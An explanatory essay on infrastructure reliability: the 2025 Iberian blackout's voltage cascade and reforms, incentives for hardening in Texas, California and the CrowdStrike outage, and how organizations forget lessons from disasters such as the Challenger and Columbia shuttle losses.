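Voltage in Spain began to vary noticeably at about 10:30. Soon after noon, power flows started to oscillate between Iberia and the rest of Europe. Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure, which damped the oscillations but left lines more lightly loaded and so raised the voltage. Operators had disconnected some shunt reactors when voltage dipped during the oscillations. At 12:32 only about 58% of reactor capacity was connected, and operators had no time to connect the rest.

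The collapse took about 90 seconds from the start of the final rise in voltage, by Digital Substation's account of the final report. The largest steps came in the last half-minute:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer trips near Granada, disconnecting 355 MW of wind and solar generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW of wind and solar generation disconnects across five provinces |
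| 12:33:19 | Iberia falls out of step with the rest of Europe, and its frequency drops |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The 2025 Iberian blackout was caused by rising voltage rather than an initial shortage of power. Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage and caused more plants to disconnect. The first three losses totalled 2,010 MW, less than the 3,000 MW that Europe's fast reserves are designed to cover. Small solar installations also disconnected, and many protection settings either did not comply with the rules or were unsuitable for the grid.

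Automatic load shedding started in both countries, as it had in July 2021, but could not stop the collapse. Disconnecting customers helps when generation falls short, but it can worsen high voltage by unloading the lines and removing equipment that absorbs reactive power. Restoration took until 00:22 in Portugal and 04:00 in Spain, according to Meyer-Tien in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*.

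The expert panel found no single root cause. The largest share of its recommendations concerned voltage control, according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026). The panel called for generators to respond to voltage changes, and for revised protection settings and permitted voltage ranges. It also recommended better detection and damping of oscillations, and defence plans that can handle fast voltage rises. It said operators should regularly test whether power stations can restart without outside help. According to Digital Substation, these tests should take place every three years, or sooner after significant changes to a plant's controls.

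The panel could not establish why some generators had tripped, because several plant owners told it that they had no fault recordings. Some other data lacked accurate time stamps, according to the panel's report, as quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026). Nineteen years earlier, UCTE had asked for minute-by-minute data from plants on local networks.

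### What was known before the blackout

ENTSO-E calls the blackout the first of its kind, because no earlier blackout on the continental grid had involved a cascade of generators disconnecting as voltage rose. That is fair for the sequence as a whole, but several of its elements were already known.

Spain's rules allowed voltage on its 400-kV network to reach 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. Meyer-Tien notes that generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 kV, so a plant might trip at, or just above, a voltage the operator considered acceptable.

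The limits on renewable plants were also well known. EPRI (2025) told ERCOT after the blackout that Spain had for many years required these plants to be able to control voltage but had not used the capability. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, had piloted new ways to control voltage. In March 2024 it sent a revised proposal to the CNMC, Spain's energy and competition regulator (CNMC, 2025). Public consultation ran from 18 November to 17 December 2024 (Smartgridsinfo, 2024). The CNMC approved the new rules on 12 June 2025, about 15 months after receiving the proposal and six weeks after the blackout.

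Faster approval might not have prevented the blackout. Plants needed equipment and tests before they could take part, and the full service did not start until nine months after approval. On that timetable, the CNMC would have had to approve the proposal by about July 2024 to have the service running in April 2025, and even then few plants would have qualified. The delay is better evidence that the reform process was slow than that faster approval would have prevented this blackout.

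### Operator, generators and government

Red Eléctrica (2025) blamed the Iberian blackout on power stations that had failed to provide the required voltage control. It argued that shunt reactors could not make up for this, and that the blackout had nothing to do with a lack of inertia (the momentum of spinning turbines). Inertia that day was above the level ENTSO-E recommends.

The large generating companies blame Red Eléctrica for the blackout. Marina Serrano, president of their association Aelec, said in June 2026 that Red Eléctrica had run the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, which comes from conventional plants whose turbines spin in step with the grid. She said it had also failed to correct a structural weakness in voltage control despite repeated warnings, as reported in Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026).

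A Spanish government committee reported in June 2025 that Red Eléctrica had scheduled too few conventional plants for voltage control and had not replaced one that became unavailable the evening before the blackout. It also found that the scheduled plants had not controlled voltage as they should, and that some generators had disconnected improperly. Ministers denied that renewable energy itself was at fault. ENTSO-E's chair, Damian Cortinas, also said that reliance on renewables had played no role, and that doubling the links to other countries would not have stopped the blackout, The Sun reported. The expert panel later criticized how Spain's renewable plants controlled voltage, which owners can change without replacing the plants.

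The CNMC approves many of the operating rules, so it has its own interest in the matter. It maintained in its *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026) that the system had the necessary rules and tools at the time. In October 2026 it formally warned Red Eléctrica over coordination failures in the blackout, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC apercibe a Red Eléctrica por fallos de coordinación* (2026).

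These accounts are largely compatible. The main disagreement is whether the scheduled plants could have controlled the voltage if they had all followed the rules. The panel's findings don't settle this, and it was not allowed to assign liability. But the rules did not say how quickly conventional plants had to respond, so even full compliance might have left too little control over a fast rise in voltage. This weakens both Red Eléctrica's case against the generators and the CNMC's defence of the rules.

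### What had changed by late 2026

The most immediate change was in daily operation, where Red Eléctrica has scheduled more gas-fired plants since the blackout to stabilise voltage. Even so, sharp voltage swings returned in autumn 2025. On 7 October the company asked for urgent changes to several operating procedures (CNMC, 2025), and the regulator approved temporary measures on 20 October. It extended them four times, then adopted an adjusted version in January 2026, to be reviewed within a year (CNMC, 2026).

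The more lasting remedy is to have wind and solar plants control voltage in response to real-time instructions. This service began on 17 March 2026, pv magazine reported. A month earlier, 365 installations had applied to join and 74 had passed the tests. By 22 June, 22,000 MW of a possible 63,000 MW of capacity had qualified, but only 8,000 MW of this was from renewables and similar plants, according to CNMC's *Resolución de 30 de junio de 2026* (2026). Taking part is voluntary, and the CNMC found that the payment might not cover a solar plant's costs at night, when it must draw grid power to provide the service. The CNMC therefore doubled the basic rate and added a higher rate for hours when a plant isn't producing.

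By late October, 15,000 MW of renewable capacity out of 32,500 MW, or 46%, had qualified (Acosta, 2026, *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón*). This is good progress in four months, and the regulator had already seen less use of gas plants for voltage problems. But the figure includes all capacity that has passed the tests, and not all of it is providing the service at any given moment.

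Other repairs are at an earlier stage:

- In June 2026 the CNMC changed the rules so that plants can be charged penalties for failing to send real-time data (CNMC's *Resolución de 19 de junio de 2026* (2026)).
- In November the cabinet approved a decree on technical requirements for connecting to the grid, according to Ingenieros.es' *El Gobierno actualiza los requisitos técnicos de conexión*.
- On 20 November it approved a grid plan running to 2030, as announced in La Moncloa's *El Gobierno impulsa la transición energética, la competitividad y la soberanía científica* (2026). The plan is worth €17.1 billion, but it also has to provide connections for up to three million homes, so only part of the money is for hardening (Economía Digital's *El Gobierno da luz verde a un plan de 17.142 millones* (2026)).
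- The CNMC has left a broader revision of the voltage-control rules for a third phase, because some of the proposals still need technical work or pilot projects.

Spain has not had another national blackout since April 2025, but the extra gas plants make it hard to tell how much of that is due to the new rules. A better test will come on mild, sunny days when demand is low and Red Eléctrica relies mainly on wind and solar plants to hold the voltage down.

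## Who pays for hardening

Spain's regulator raised its payments for voltage control because solar plants might otherwise have lost money by providing it at night. Most hardening raises a similar problem, because the equipment's owner pays for it while most of the loss from an outage falls on other people. When pipes froze at a Texas power station in 2021, the owner lost a few days' sales, but its customers lost heat and, in many places, safe tap water.

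### Why owners spend too little on reliability

In most markets, people who badly need a scarce product can pay more to get it. *The Economics of Electricity Reliability* (Borenstein, Bushnell and Mansur, 2023) explains why this is difficult on a shared grid. When supply runs short, operators usually cut off whole neighbourhoods at random, regardless of which retailer failed to buy enough power. Retailers therefore have little reason to pay extra for dependable generation, because it would protect their own customers no better than a careless retailer's.

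Customers would also notice little benefit in a normal year. From 2015 to 2020, the average American customer lost power for 5.67 hours a year. Local distribution faults accounted for 87% of that time, and power stations and high-voltage lines for only about 45 minutes.

People can still buy some protection, such as a generator or a battery. *Electric power resilience* notes that customers may be able to limit the damage from long outages more cheaply than a utility can, but that this leaves open who should bear the risk. *The Challenges of Incorporating Consumer Reliability Preferences* (2024) suggests letting retail customers opt out of some or all of the cost of reserve capacity. This would be fair to everyone else only if the operator could disconnect the customers who opted out when there is a shortage, and even then it would be a partial solution.

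### The investment rule and a Texas example

A hardening measure is worth its cost if

Δp × L > C,

where Δp is the yearly fall in the probability of an outage, L is the loss from the outage and C is the yearly cost of the measure. In the social version, L includes everyone's losses. In the private version, it includes only what the owner would lose in sales, repairs, fines and compensation, and C leaves out any cost that the owner can pass on. Owners have too little incentive when a measure passes the social test but fails the private one.

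Suppose a 100 MW gas plant in Texas can keep running through a 60-hour emergency at the 2021 price cap of $9,000 per megawatt-hour (MWh). It earns

100 × 60 × $9,000 = $54 million,

or $5.4 million a year if such an event comes once a decade. This is revenue rather than profit, and gas was also extremely expensive during the freeze. It also assumes that the plant would certainly fail without winterization and certainly run with it. If winterization raised the chance of running by 40 percentage points, the expected gain would be about $2.2 million a year.

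Published estimates of the cost of winterizing Texas's energy infrastructure differ widely. *Cost of Texas' 2021 deep freeze justifies weatherization*, a Dallas Fed analysis by Golding, Kumar and Mertens, updated figures that FERC and NERC published after the 2011 freeze. *Winterization of Texan power system infrastructure is profitable but risky* (Gruber, Gauster and colleagues, 2021) counted gas wells together with the plants they supply.

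| Estimate | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Golding and colleagues | Recommended equipment at all 162 Texas gas plants | Up to $95 million, once |
| Golding and colleagues | Winter equipment for oil and gas wells across the state | $85 million–$200 million a year |
| Gruber and colleagues | Gas plants and the wells that supply them | About $450 million per 1,000 MW, once |

By the Dallas Fed's figures, the equipment costs at most about $590,000 per plant. Spread over 30 years at 5% interest, that is roughly $38,000 a year before upkeep, a small fraction of the $2.2 million. By Gruber and colleagues' figures, protecting 100 MW costs $45 million, or about $2.9 million a year. That is worth paying if winterization works perfectly, but not if it raises the chance of running by only 40 percentage points. The plant's owner therefore has a very strong financial case for installing heaters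 and insulation at the plant, but a much weaker one for protecting the whole gas supply, most of which the owner does not control.

Gruber and colleagues also tested the 2021 power system against 71 years of past weather and found nine severe shortages. Full winterization would avoid an expected $11.7 billion in losses over 30 years, with each lost MWh valued at the price cap. Without the 2021 freeze, the figure is still $9.2 billion, so the investment would have looked worthwhile beforehand. But the result depends heavily on the temperature at which plants are assumed to fail. Lowering that temperature by 3°C cuts the simulated shortages by more than two-thirds.

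### What an outage costs customers

The social test requires an estimate of the value of lost load, which is the cost to customers of each unit of electricity they needed but didn't receive. Golding and colleagues estimated it at $6,733 per MWh for firms and $117.60 per MWh for households. At those values, the 2021 outage, which cut an average of nearly 14,000 MW over 70.5 hours, cost $4.3 billion. They reasoned that Texas could justify spending up to $430 million a year on prevention, since such cold comes about once a decade.

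The household figure is much too low for a winter emergency. It is close to the ordinary retail price of electricity, which implies that a night without heat costs a family little more than the electricity it would have used. Early estimates of the storm's total economic damage ranged from $80 billion to $130 billion. Dividing those estimates by the 987,000 MWh that customers did not receive gives about $81,000 to $132,000 per MWh, or nine to 15 times the price cap. This probably overstates the cost of the outage itself, because ice and cold would have done some damage even with the power on.

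Borenstein and colleagues point out that the loss from an outage depends on circumstances such as the weather, so no single value can be right for every outage. A third night without heating is presumably worse than an hour's cut on a mild afternoon. But the social value of keeping a plant running in February 2021 was probably well above what its owner could earn. If customers valued power at $27,000 per MWh, three times the cap, the 100 MW plant would be worth $16.2 million a year to them and $5.4 million to its owner.

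Chuck Watson, a disaster modeller at Enki Research, estimated that preventive measures costing a few hundred million dollars could have avoided about 90% of losses of up to $90 billion, according to Claims Journal's *Texas Deep Freeze Could Cost $90 Billion in Losses, Modeler Says* (2021). He made that estimate within days of the storm, and Gruber and colleagues' cost figures imply that the measures would have cost billions. Even at that price, winterization would be worth it for society as a whole.

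### Why the private incentive still failed

Underestimating the risk is the simplest explanation, but it cannot be the whole one. Texas had gone decades without a freeze as damaging as that of 1989, and ERCOT underestimated winter demand and overestimated available generation, according to the Dallas Fed. Still, at $38,000 a year, the basic equipment would pay for itself even if the owner expected such a freeze less than once in 500 years.

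Owners may instead have thought their plants were already safe. Most of the units that froze in 2021 did so at temperatures they were rated to withstand. An owner who trusts that rating sees no reason to buy heaters, however cheap, because he doesn't expect them to make failure less likely.

Uncertain fuel supply also reduces the return on winterizing a plant. If a winterized plant has only a 50% chance of receiving gas in a freeze, its expected gain falls by half. Vistra, one of the largest generators in Texas, lost more than $1.5 billion in the 2021 storm, largely because gas was scarce and very expensive. A plant owner can store backup fuel or sign a firmer supply contract, but cannot install heaters on gas wells that other companies own.

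Forward contracts, in which a generator sells its power in advance, have a less obvious effect. If it has sold a quantity Q at price F and actually produces q, its revenue is

F × Q + P × (q − Q),

where P is the market price on the day. A generator that produces nothing has to buy Q at the market price to honour the contract. Failure therefore still costs it P for every MWh, and the contract leaves the incentive to run intact. The incentive disappears if the contract excuses the generator from delivering when its plant breaks down, because the buyer then bears the cost of replacement power.

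The possibility of bankruptcy also gives a company less reason to insure itself against the worst case. A company with $20 million of assets cannot lose more than that, even if replacement power costs $54 million. In March 2021, Brazos Electric, a cooperative that supplied rural utilities, filed for bankruptcy after ERCOT billed it more than $2 billion for the storm.

Investors may also avoid a measure that is profitable on average because its return is irregular. At Gruber and colleagues' rate of nine events in 71 years, there is a roughly even chance that five years pass without one. A manager who spends money on the measure could easily leave the company before it prevents any losses.

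### The case for scarcity pricing

Economists who favour high prices in a shortage make the serious argument that a price of $9,000 rewards every plant that runs, whatever would otherwise have stopped it. The regulator doesn't need to know whether a given plant needs heaters, spare fuel or better-trained staff, and owners with the cheapest remedies are likely to act first. A mandate, by contrast, tends to cover the parts that failed last time.

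Texas batteries are good evidence that prices can encourage investment in hardening. The head of one storage company told The Texas Tribune (2026) that high summer prices in 2022 and 2023 led to a surge of battery construction. One morning during Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, batteries briefly supplied more than 7,000 MW, or 9.5% of the grid's power.

But batteries can earn money on many hot evenings every year, while a heated sensing line may earn nothing for a decade. Mays, Craig and colleagues traced the problem in Texas to investors' aversion to risk and the lack of a complete market for trading risk. In principle, a retailer worried about high prices could pay a generator for a long-term guarantee, giving it steady income to spend on winterization. If few such contracts exist, generators have to recover the cost of winterization from occasional price spikes.

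The price cap weakens the signal further. *Electricity Market-Clearing With Extreme Events* (2024) argues that a cap seems to protect consumers but may lead investors to expect lower prices than a market that fully accounted for risk would produce. After the 2021 storm, the Texas utility commission cut the cap to $5,000, which reduces the example plant's earnings from the emergency to $30 million. The cut was understandable when buyers faced ruinous bills, but it means investors cannot count on regulators to leave extreme prices alone. Scarcity pricing is useful alongside winterization rules but seems a poor substitute for them.

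### Rates, state money, mandates and insurance

Regulated utilities can recover the cost of hardening through customers' bills, usually with a return for shareholders. This gives them steady funding. An executive of one such utility, Entergy Texas, argued for long-term programmes of this kind at a conference that Latitude Media covered. But a utility that earns a return on whatever it builds has a reason to prefer expensive projects, so regulators have to check that each one is worthwhile. Latitude Media also cites a report that found a $500 billion gap in the money needed to harden US electricity systems against climate change.

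Competitive generators in Texas have no regulated rate through which to recover the cost of heaters. After the 2021 storm, FERC and NERC staff recommended that generators be able to recover winterization costs, according to Holland & Knight's *FERC And NERC Issue Critical Report On February 2021 Freeze* (2021). In a competitive market, this requires either a new payment or a mandate that raises all owners' costs together, allowing prices to rise.

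A mandate without compensation is quick to write and does not depend on owners' guesses about the next freeze. But it can push a barely profitable plant into retirement, which is one reason to allow exceptions, and it still requires inspectors. The Texas Tribune reported that in August 2025 Texas's state auditor found the Railroad Commission was not adequately verifying that gas suppliers had prepared for winter. The commission disputed the finding and said it had conducted more than 7,400 inspections that fiscal year.

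State funding keeps owners from bearing the whole cost, but officials may spend it on something other than the known weakness. The Texas legislature set aside billions of dollars to encourage new gas plants. New plants add capacity and are cheaper to winterize than old ones, but the money doesn't directly harden existing plants or the wells that supply them.

Insurance mostly redistributes losses rather than reducing them. Early estimates put insured losses from the 2021 storm at $10 billion to $20 billion, a modest share of the total. A homeowner's policy pays for burst pipes but gives a power station's owner no reason to insulate the station's pipes. Insurance encourages hardening when the equipment's owner holds the policy and the premium depends on the equipment's condition, as with nuclear plants, where INPO's grades affect premiums.

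### Liability and California's wildfires

Texas courts have largely blocked lawsuits that would make generators and ERCOT pay for blackouts. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, and an appeals court in Houston found that wholesale generators owe retail customers no duty to provide continuous power.

California treats wildfires very differently. Under a doctrine called inverse condemnation, a utility whose equipment starts a fire must pay for the property damage even if it was not negligent. In November 2018 a worn hook broke on a transmission tower almost a century old, owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). The resulting Camp Fire killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E filed for bankruptcy two months later, facing potential fire liabilities of more than $30 billion. It eventually settled claims from several years of fires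 for $25.5 billion:

- $13.5 billion for victims, about half of it in PG&E shares
- $11 billion for insurers and investors who had bought their claims
- $1 billion for local governments and other public bodies.

Paying victims partly in shares made their compensation depend on the future of the company that had burned their homes.

A 2019 state law then set up a $21 billion fund for future fires, with money from customers and shareholders. The law also required the three large private utilities to spend $5 billion on fire safety without earning a return on shareholders' money. After the Eaton Fire near Los Angeles in January 2025, for which Southern California Edison faced heavy claims, the legislature added $18 billion.

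Liability on this scale changed what utilities do. PG&E trimmed more trees, began burying lines, and set its equipment to cut power within a fraction of a second when something touches a wire. In areas with these faster settings, it reported 68% fewer ignitions in 2022 than the recent average. The figure is PG&E's own, and weather may explain part of the drop, but cutting power faster directly reduces the chance of a spark.

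The same incentive also led PG&E to turn off the power in dangerous winds. Shutoffs in October 2019 left more than two million people without electricity. A utility faces ruinous claims if its line starts a fire but pays little or nothing for most blackouts, so it has reason to accept more blackouts to avoid fires. Sometimes that is the right choice, since a day without power usually does less harm than a fire that burns a town. But the imbalance in liability gives the utility reason to put too little weight on the harm shutoffs do to customers, including those who depend on medical equipment.

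The California case also shows how bankruptcy limits deterrence. PG&E already faced the prospect of paying for fires before 2018, but it did not replace the hook. Once the claims exceeded what PG&E could pay, the state had to choose between protecting victims and keeping the utility solvent. The fund keeps utilities solvent but spreads much of the loss to customers. Liability therefore seems to work best alongside inspections, which can find a worn part before it causes a fire.

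### Whether voters reward prevention

State funds and utility rates depend on politicians and the regulators they appoint, who may gain little from a disaster that does not happen. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) found that the US president's party won more votes in counties where the federal government had spent more on disaster relief, but that preparedness spending had no detectable effect on its vote. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in future damage.

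Voters elsewhere have also rewarded disaster relief. *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?* (Bechtel and Hainmueller, 2011) found that the German government's response to the 2002 Elbe flood raised the ruling party's vote share by about seven percentage points in affected areas. About a quarter of that gain remained in 2005, and none by 2009.

It is harder to show that voters are indifferent to prevention. Preparedness budgets are much smaller than relief budgets, so voters may not have noticed the spending, or the effect may have been too small to detect. Bechtel and Mannino used surveys in *Ready When the Big One Comes?* and found that people who had lived through disasters were no more likely to support preparedness spending. This fits the 2009 result and is evidence against the idea that disasters create demand for hardening.

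Voters may have a reasonable motive for not rewarding prevention, rather than simply being short-sighted. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) model voters who can see that a flooded town needs help but cannot easily tell useful prevention from a favour to a contractor. If this explanation is right, publishing inspections and test results could help politicians as well as engineers, because voters could use them to judge the work.

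Voters will sometimes pay to prevent future failures. Texans approved the state's fund for power plants by a wide margin in a 2023 referendum. But the vote came less than three years after the blackouts, and the money was for visible new plants rather than insulation on old ones.

### Service credits and customers' losses

Software vendors limit their liability by contract, so the gap between their costs and their customers' losses can be even wider than on the grid. Cloud companies usually compensate customers with service credits, which are discounts on future bills. Under Amazon's standard terms for its main computing service, the credit is 10% of the monthly charge if the service is available for less than 99.99% of the month, 30% below 99% and 100% below 95%.

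The credit depends on the customer's bill, not its losses. If a retailer pays $100,000 a month and loses the service for 15 hours, availability over a 30-day month is 705/720, or 97.9%, so the credit is $30,000. That is far more than the roughly $2,100 the retailer paid for those hours. But if the retailer loses $50,000 of profit an hour, it loses $750,000 in total, and the credit covers 4% of that.

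On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers worldwide. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500, excluding Microsoft, with airlines losing an average of $143 million each, according to Claims Journal's *Fortune 500's Insured Losses for CrowdStrike Could Reach $1 Billion* (2024). Parametrix expected cyber insurance to cover no more than 10% to 20% of the total.

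CrowdStrike has reported $195.9 million in expenses related to the outage, less than 4% of Parametrix's estimate. *Commitments and Contingencies*, from its annual accounts, lists $60.1 million and $117.7 million over two financial years, after insurance, and the company reported another $18.1 million for the three months to April 2026. It expected much of its continuing expense to be for lawyers and other professionals. The total excludes the special packages CrowdStrike offered to keep customers and any business it lost, so the full cost to the company was higher.

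United Airlines has recovered part of its loss from its own insurers. It puts its covered loss at $113.7 million, of which it must bear the first $50 million (Insurance Business, *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim*, 2026). United says seven insurers paid their full limits, while Homesite refused to pay $5 million. Homesite has asked a court to rule that it owes nothing, alleging that United wrongly counted money it had already recovered from third parties towards its $50 million share (Romero, *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered*, 2026). Whoever wins, such insurance does little to make a software vendor test its updates unless the insurers can recover the money from the vendor.

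### Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike

Delta Air Lines is trying to make CrowdStrike cover its losses. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights and claims $550 million in lost revenue and extra costs, though it saved $50 million on fuel, Gizmodo reported. CrowdStrike's lawyers said in August 2024 that the contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions, which would be at most 2% of the $500 million net loss.

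On 16 May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass against CrowdStrike. The judge noted Delta's allegation that testing CrowdStrike's update on one computer would have revealed the error. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that much of the lawsuit could go ahead. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* emphasised that the judge had thrown out claims of fraud, product liability and deceptive practices, and that the contract might cap any damages. Whether damages are capped matters more for CrowdStrike's incentives than how many claims survived.

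CrowdStrike can reasonably argue that Delta made its own losses worse. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's slow recovery on its outdated systems and its refusal of help, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. United cancelled just over 1,600 flights and was fully back online by the morning of 22 July, while Delta's disruption lasted well into that week. The airlines' systems differ, so this does not prove that Delta was careless. But if a vendor had to pay every customer's full loss, it would also be paying for some customers' poor preparation, and those customers would have less reason to improve it.

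Other plaintiffs have had less success than Delta. CrowdStrike announced that a federal court had dismissed a lawsuit by airline passengers because federal law bars state-law claims related to airline services. An appeals court upheld that decision on 20 May 2026. The lower court also dismissed a shareholder lawsuit in January 2026.

Delta and CrowdStrike were still gathering evidence for Delta's case when CrowdStrike published its accounts for the quarter to April 2026. An award far above the contractual cap would give other software vendors a strong financial reason to test updates more carefully. If the cap holds, Delta could win but spend more on the case than it is awarded. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity specialist, told Security Management that under most security vendors' contracts, a successful plaintiff's legal costs would probably be much larger than the judgment.

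## How organizations and the public forget disasters

Hardening lasts only if staff maintain the equipment, practice the procedures and keep following the rules, sometimes for decades before the same stress returns. *Conceptualizing Organizational Forgetting in a Crisis Context* (Broekema, 2025) defines organizational forgetting as the unintended loss of knowledge or practices that an organization once had. The term is partly a metaphor, since only people remember things, but organizations do stop doing what they learned to do after a disaster.

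### How lessons are lost

Staff turnover is the most obvious way organisations forget disasters. People who worked through a crisis often know things that were never written into the procedures, and Broekema argues that a wave of retirements or a reorganisation can remove much of this knowledge at once. The written rules remain, but later staff may not know why a rule exists, so they have trouble judging which exceptions are safe and may see it as red tape.

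Years without a disaster also create pressure to cut prevention budgets. If a utility trims its trees for ten years without a blackout, it cannot tell from its accounts whether the trimming prevented one or was unnecessary. Suppose a cut in the trimming budget doubles the yearly chance of a blackout from 2% to 4%. The manager who makes the cut still has a 0.96⁵ ≈ 82% chance of seeing no blackout in the next five years, and may reasonably conclude that the extra trimming had been a waste of money.

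The sociologist Diane Vaughan described another way organizations forget, which she called the normalization of deviance. When engineers see a small departure from the design and nothing bad happens, they come to regard it as normal. They then judge the next, slightly larger departure against the new normal instead of the original design, so the safety margin can disappear without anyone knowingly breaking a rule.

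Broekema expects that a lesson is least likely to be lost when the same people learn, store and apply it, and most likely to be lost when an external inquiry has to pass it on. This ranking is based on theory, not measurement. An independent investigator is more likely to expose an owner's failings, but if Broekema is right, the owner's staff are less likely to absorb the findings.

Some forgetting is harmless or even useful, since threats change and nobody can practise for everything, but forgetting is harmful when the threat remains.

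### The depreciation model

The standard model treats experience as a stock that loses a fixed share each period:

K(t) = (1 − d)K(t−1) + new experience,

where K(t) is the useful experience an organisation has in year t and d is the share it loses each year. Without new experience, the time until half is left is

ln 0.5 / ln(1 − d).

Suppose a utility has 100 units of experience just after a blackout and loses 11% a year. It would have 89 units after one year, 56 after five, 50 after about 5.9 and 31 after ten. At that rate, Texas generators would have kept less than a third of what they learned in the 2011 freeze by the time of the 2021 freeze.

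In the long run, regular practice matters more than the severity of the first incident. New experience can come from drills, minor incidents or other companies' failures. The utility in the example needs 11 new units of experience a year to keep its stock at 100. If it gains only three, its stock eventually settles at 3/0.11, or about 27, however severe the original blackout was.

A constant rate of loss is a simplification. *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors*, by Liu and Triantis, simulates firms whose knowledge grows while their attention to safety exceeds their current knowledge, and declines once attention falls below that level. Simulated firms that put more emphasis on safety had fewer errors, and so learned less from failure. The simulation uses no new data, but the problem is plausible for any industry that becomes so safe that it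 has few accidents to learn from.

### Rockets and drug companies

The 11% in the example comes from Madsen and Desai's (2010) study of space launches, *Failing to Learn?*, which found that organisations learned more from failures than from successes and forgot what they learned from failures more slowly. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the study covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Madsen and Desai estimated how each organisation's record affected the chance that its next launch would succeed, allowing older experience to count for less. After a year, organisations retained 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. Those rates imply a half-life of about six years for knowledge from failures and about eight months for knowledge from successes.

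These estimates use launch results as a measure of knowledge, so they cannot separate what engineers remembered from what they had already built into a redesigned rocket. Organisations that failed too often may have stopped launching, which would make the survivors look like better learners. Launch teams may also use their procedures several times a year, while a grid operator can go a whole career without restarting a dead network. The skills needed in a large blackout may therefore fade faster than the six-year figure suggests.

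Other evidence suggests that attention to safety rises after a serious error and then falls again. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, developed this idea from NASA's two shuttle disasters and tested it on drug companies. According to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*, 48 of the 146 companies studied had a serious error between 1997 and 2004, such as withdrawing a drug for safety reasons or having to add a boxed warning to its label. After an error, companies applied for fewer patents, did more drug testing and published more articles connected with new clinical trials, but this extra caution faded over time.

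A company that has solved a problem can sensibly test less, so a fall in testing is not always a sign of forgetting. But Haunschild and colleagues also found that the activities that replaced safety work led to later errors, which is harder to explain as a healthy return to normal. It is uncertain how well this result applies to electricity, because a drug company chooses between safety and new products, while a utility more likely chooses between maintenance and lower costs.

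Some failures hold people's attention longer than others. Madsen and Desai (2024), in *Change at Last, but When Does Change Last?*, found support for three influences: how complex the failure was, whether the firm was to blame, and whether its staff still used routines related to the ones that failed. They argue that these conditions remind employees that similar problems may exist elsewhere in the firm. The third condition is weak for winter preparation, because staff have little reason to think about frozen pipes for most of the year. An owner who blames the weather for a failure also has less reason to keep thinking about it.

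### Challenger and Columbia

NASA lost two space shuttles 17 years apart, and in both cases its engineers had seen the fault on earlier flights. On 28 January 1986 hot gas escaped through a joint in one of Challenger's booster rockets, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint. Engineers had found erosion on an O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, and more after later flights. Because the joint held each time, NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, came to accept some erosion.

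In 1985 NASA placed a launch constraint on the shuttle's booster joint, which should have grounded the shuttle until engineers had dealt with the problem, but the responsible manager kept waiving it. The night before Challenger's final launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F (12°C), the coldest joint temperature on any flight until then. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers.

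NASA stopped flying the shuttle for 32 months. It redesigned the joint, adding a third O-ring and heaters, and set up a new safety office that reported to the head of the agency.

During Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry and destroyed the shuttle, again killing seven people. The design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures, and that NASA had come to regard the damage as a routine repair job.

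The clearest warning came three months before the Columbia disaster, when foam from the tank hit one of Atlantis's boosters. The mission succeeded, and there was little follow-up, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). Endeavour flew next, then Columbia. After foam fatally damaged Columbia, by contrast, investigators conducted more than 200 interviews, went through 30,000 documents and made 29 recommendations, as strategy+business recounts.

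One of two plausible explanations for the second disaster is that NASA forgot the first. The investigation board found that the shuttle programme had lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, and that the programme funded the safety staff who were supposed to check it. This fits the pattern of attention rising and then fading.

The other explanation is that NASA never learned the general lesson. The tank had shed foam since the first flight in 1981, and the 1986 reforms did not end the habit of treating a recurring fault as safe if it had not yet caused a disaster. Both explanations are probably partly right, but they call for different remedies. Drills and stable budgets help an organisation keep a lesson it has learned, but to learn the general lesson in the first place, investigators need to look beyond the part that broke.

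### Floods and new villages

Public memory of disasters seems to last about as long as the people who lived through them. In *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019) studied 1,293 Czech settlements founded over nine centuries that included seven extreme floods. For about one generation after each flood, people founded new settlements in safer places, but the second generation built closer to the river again. The researchers concluded that memory of a flood depends on living witnesses.

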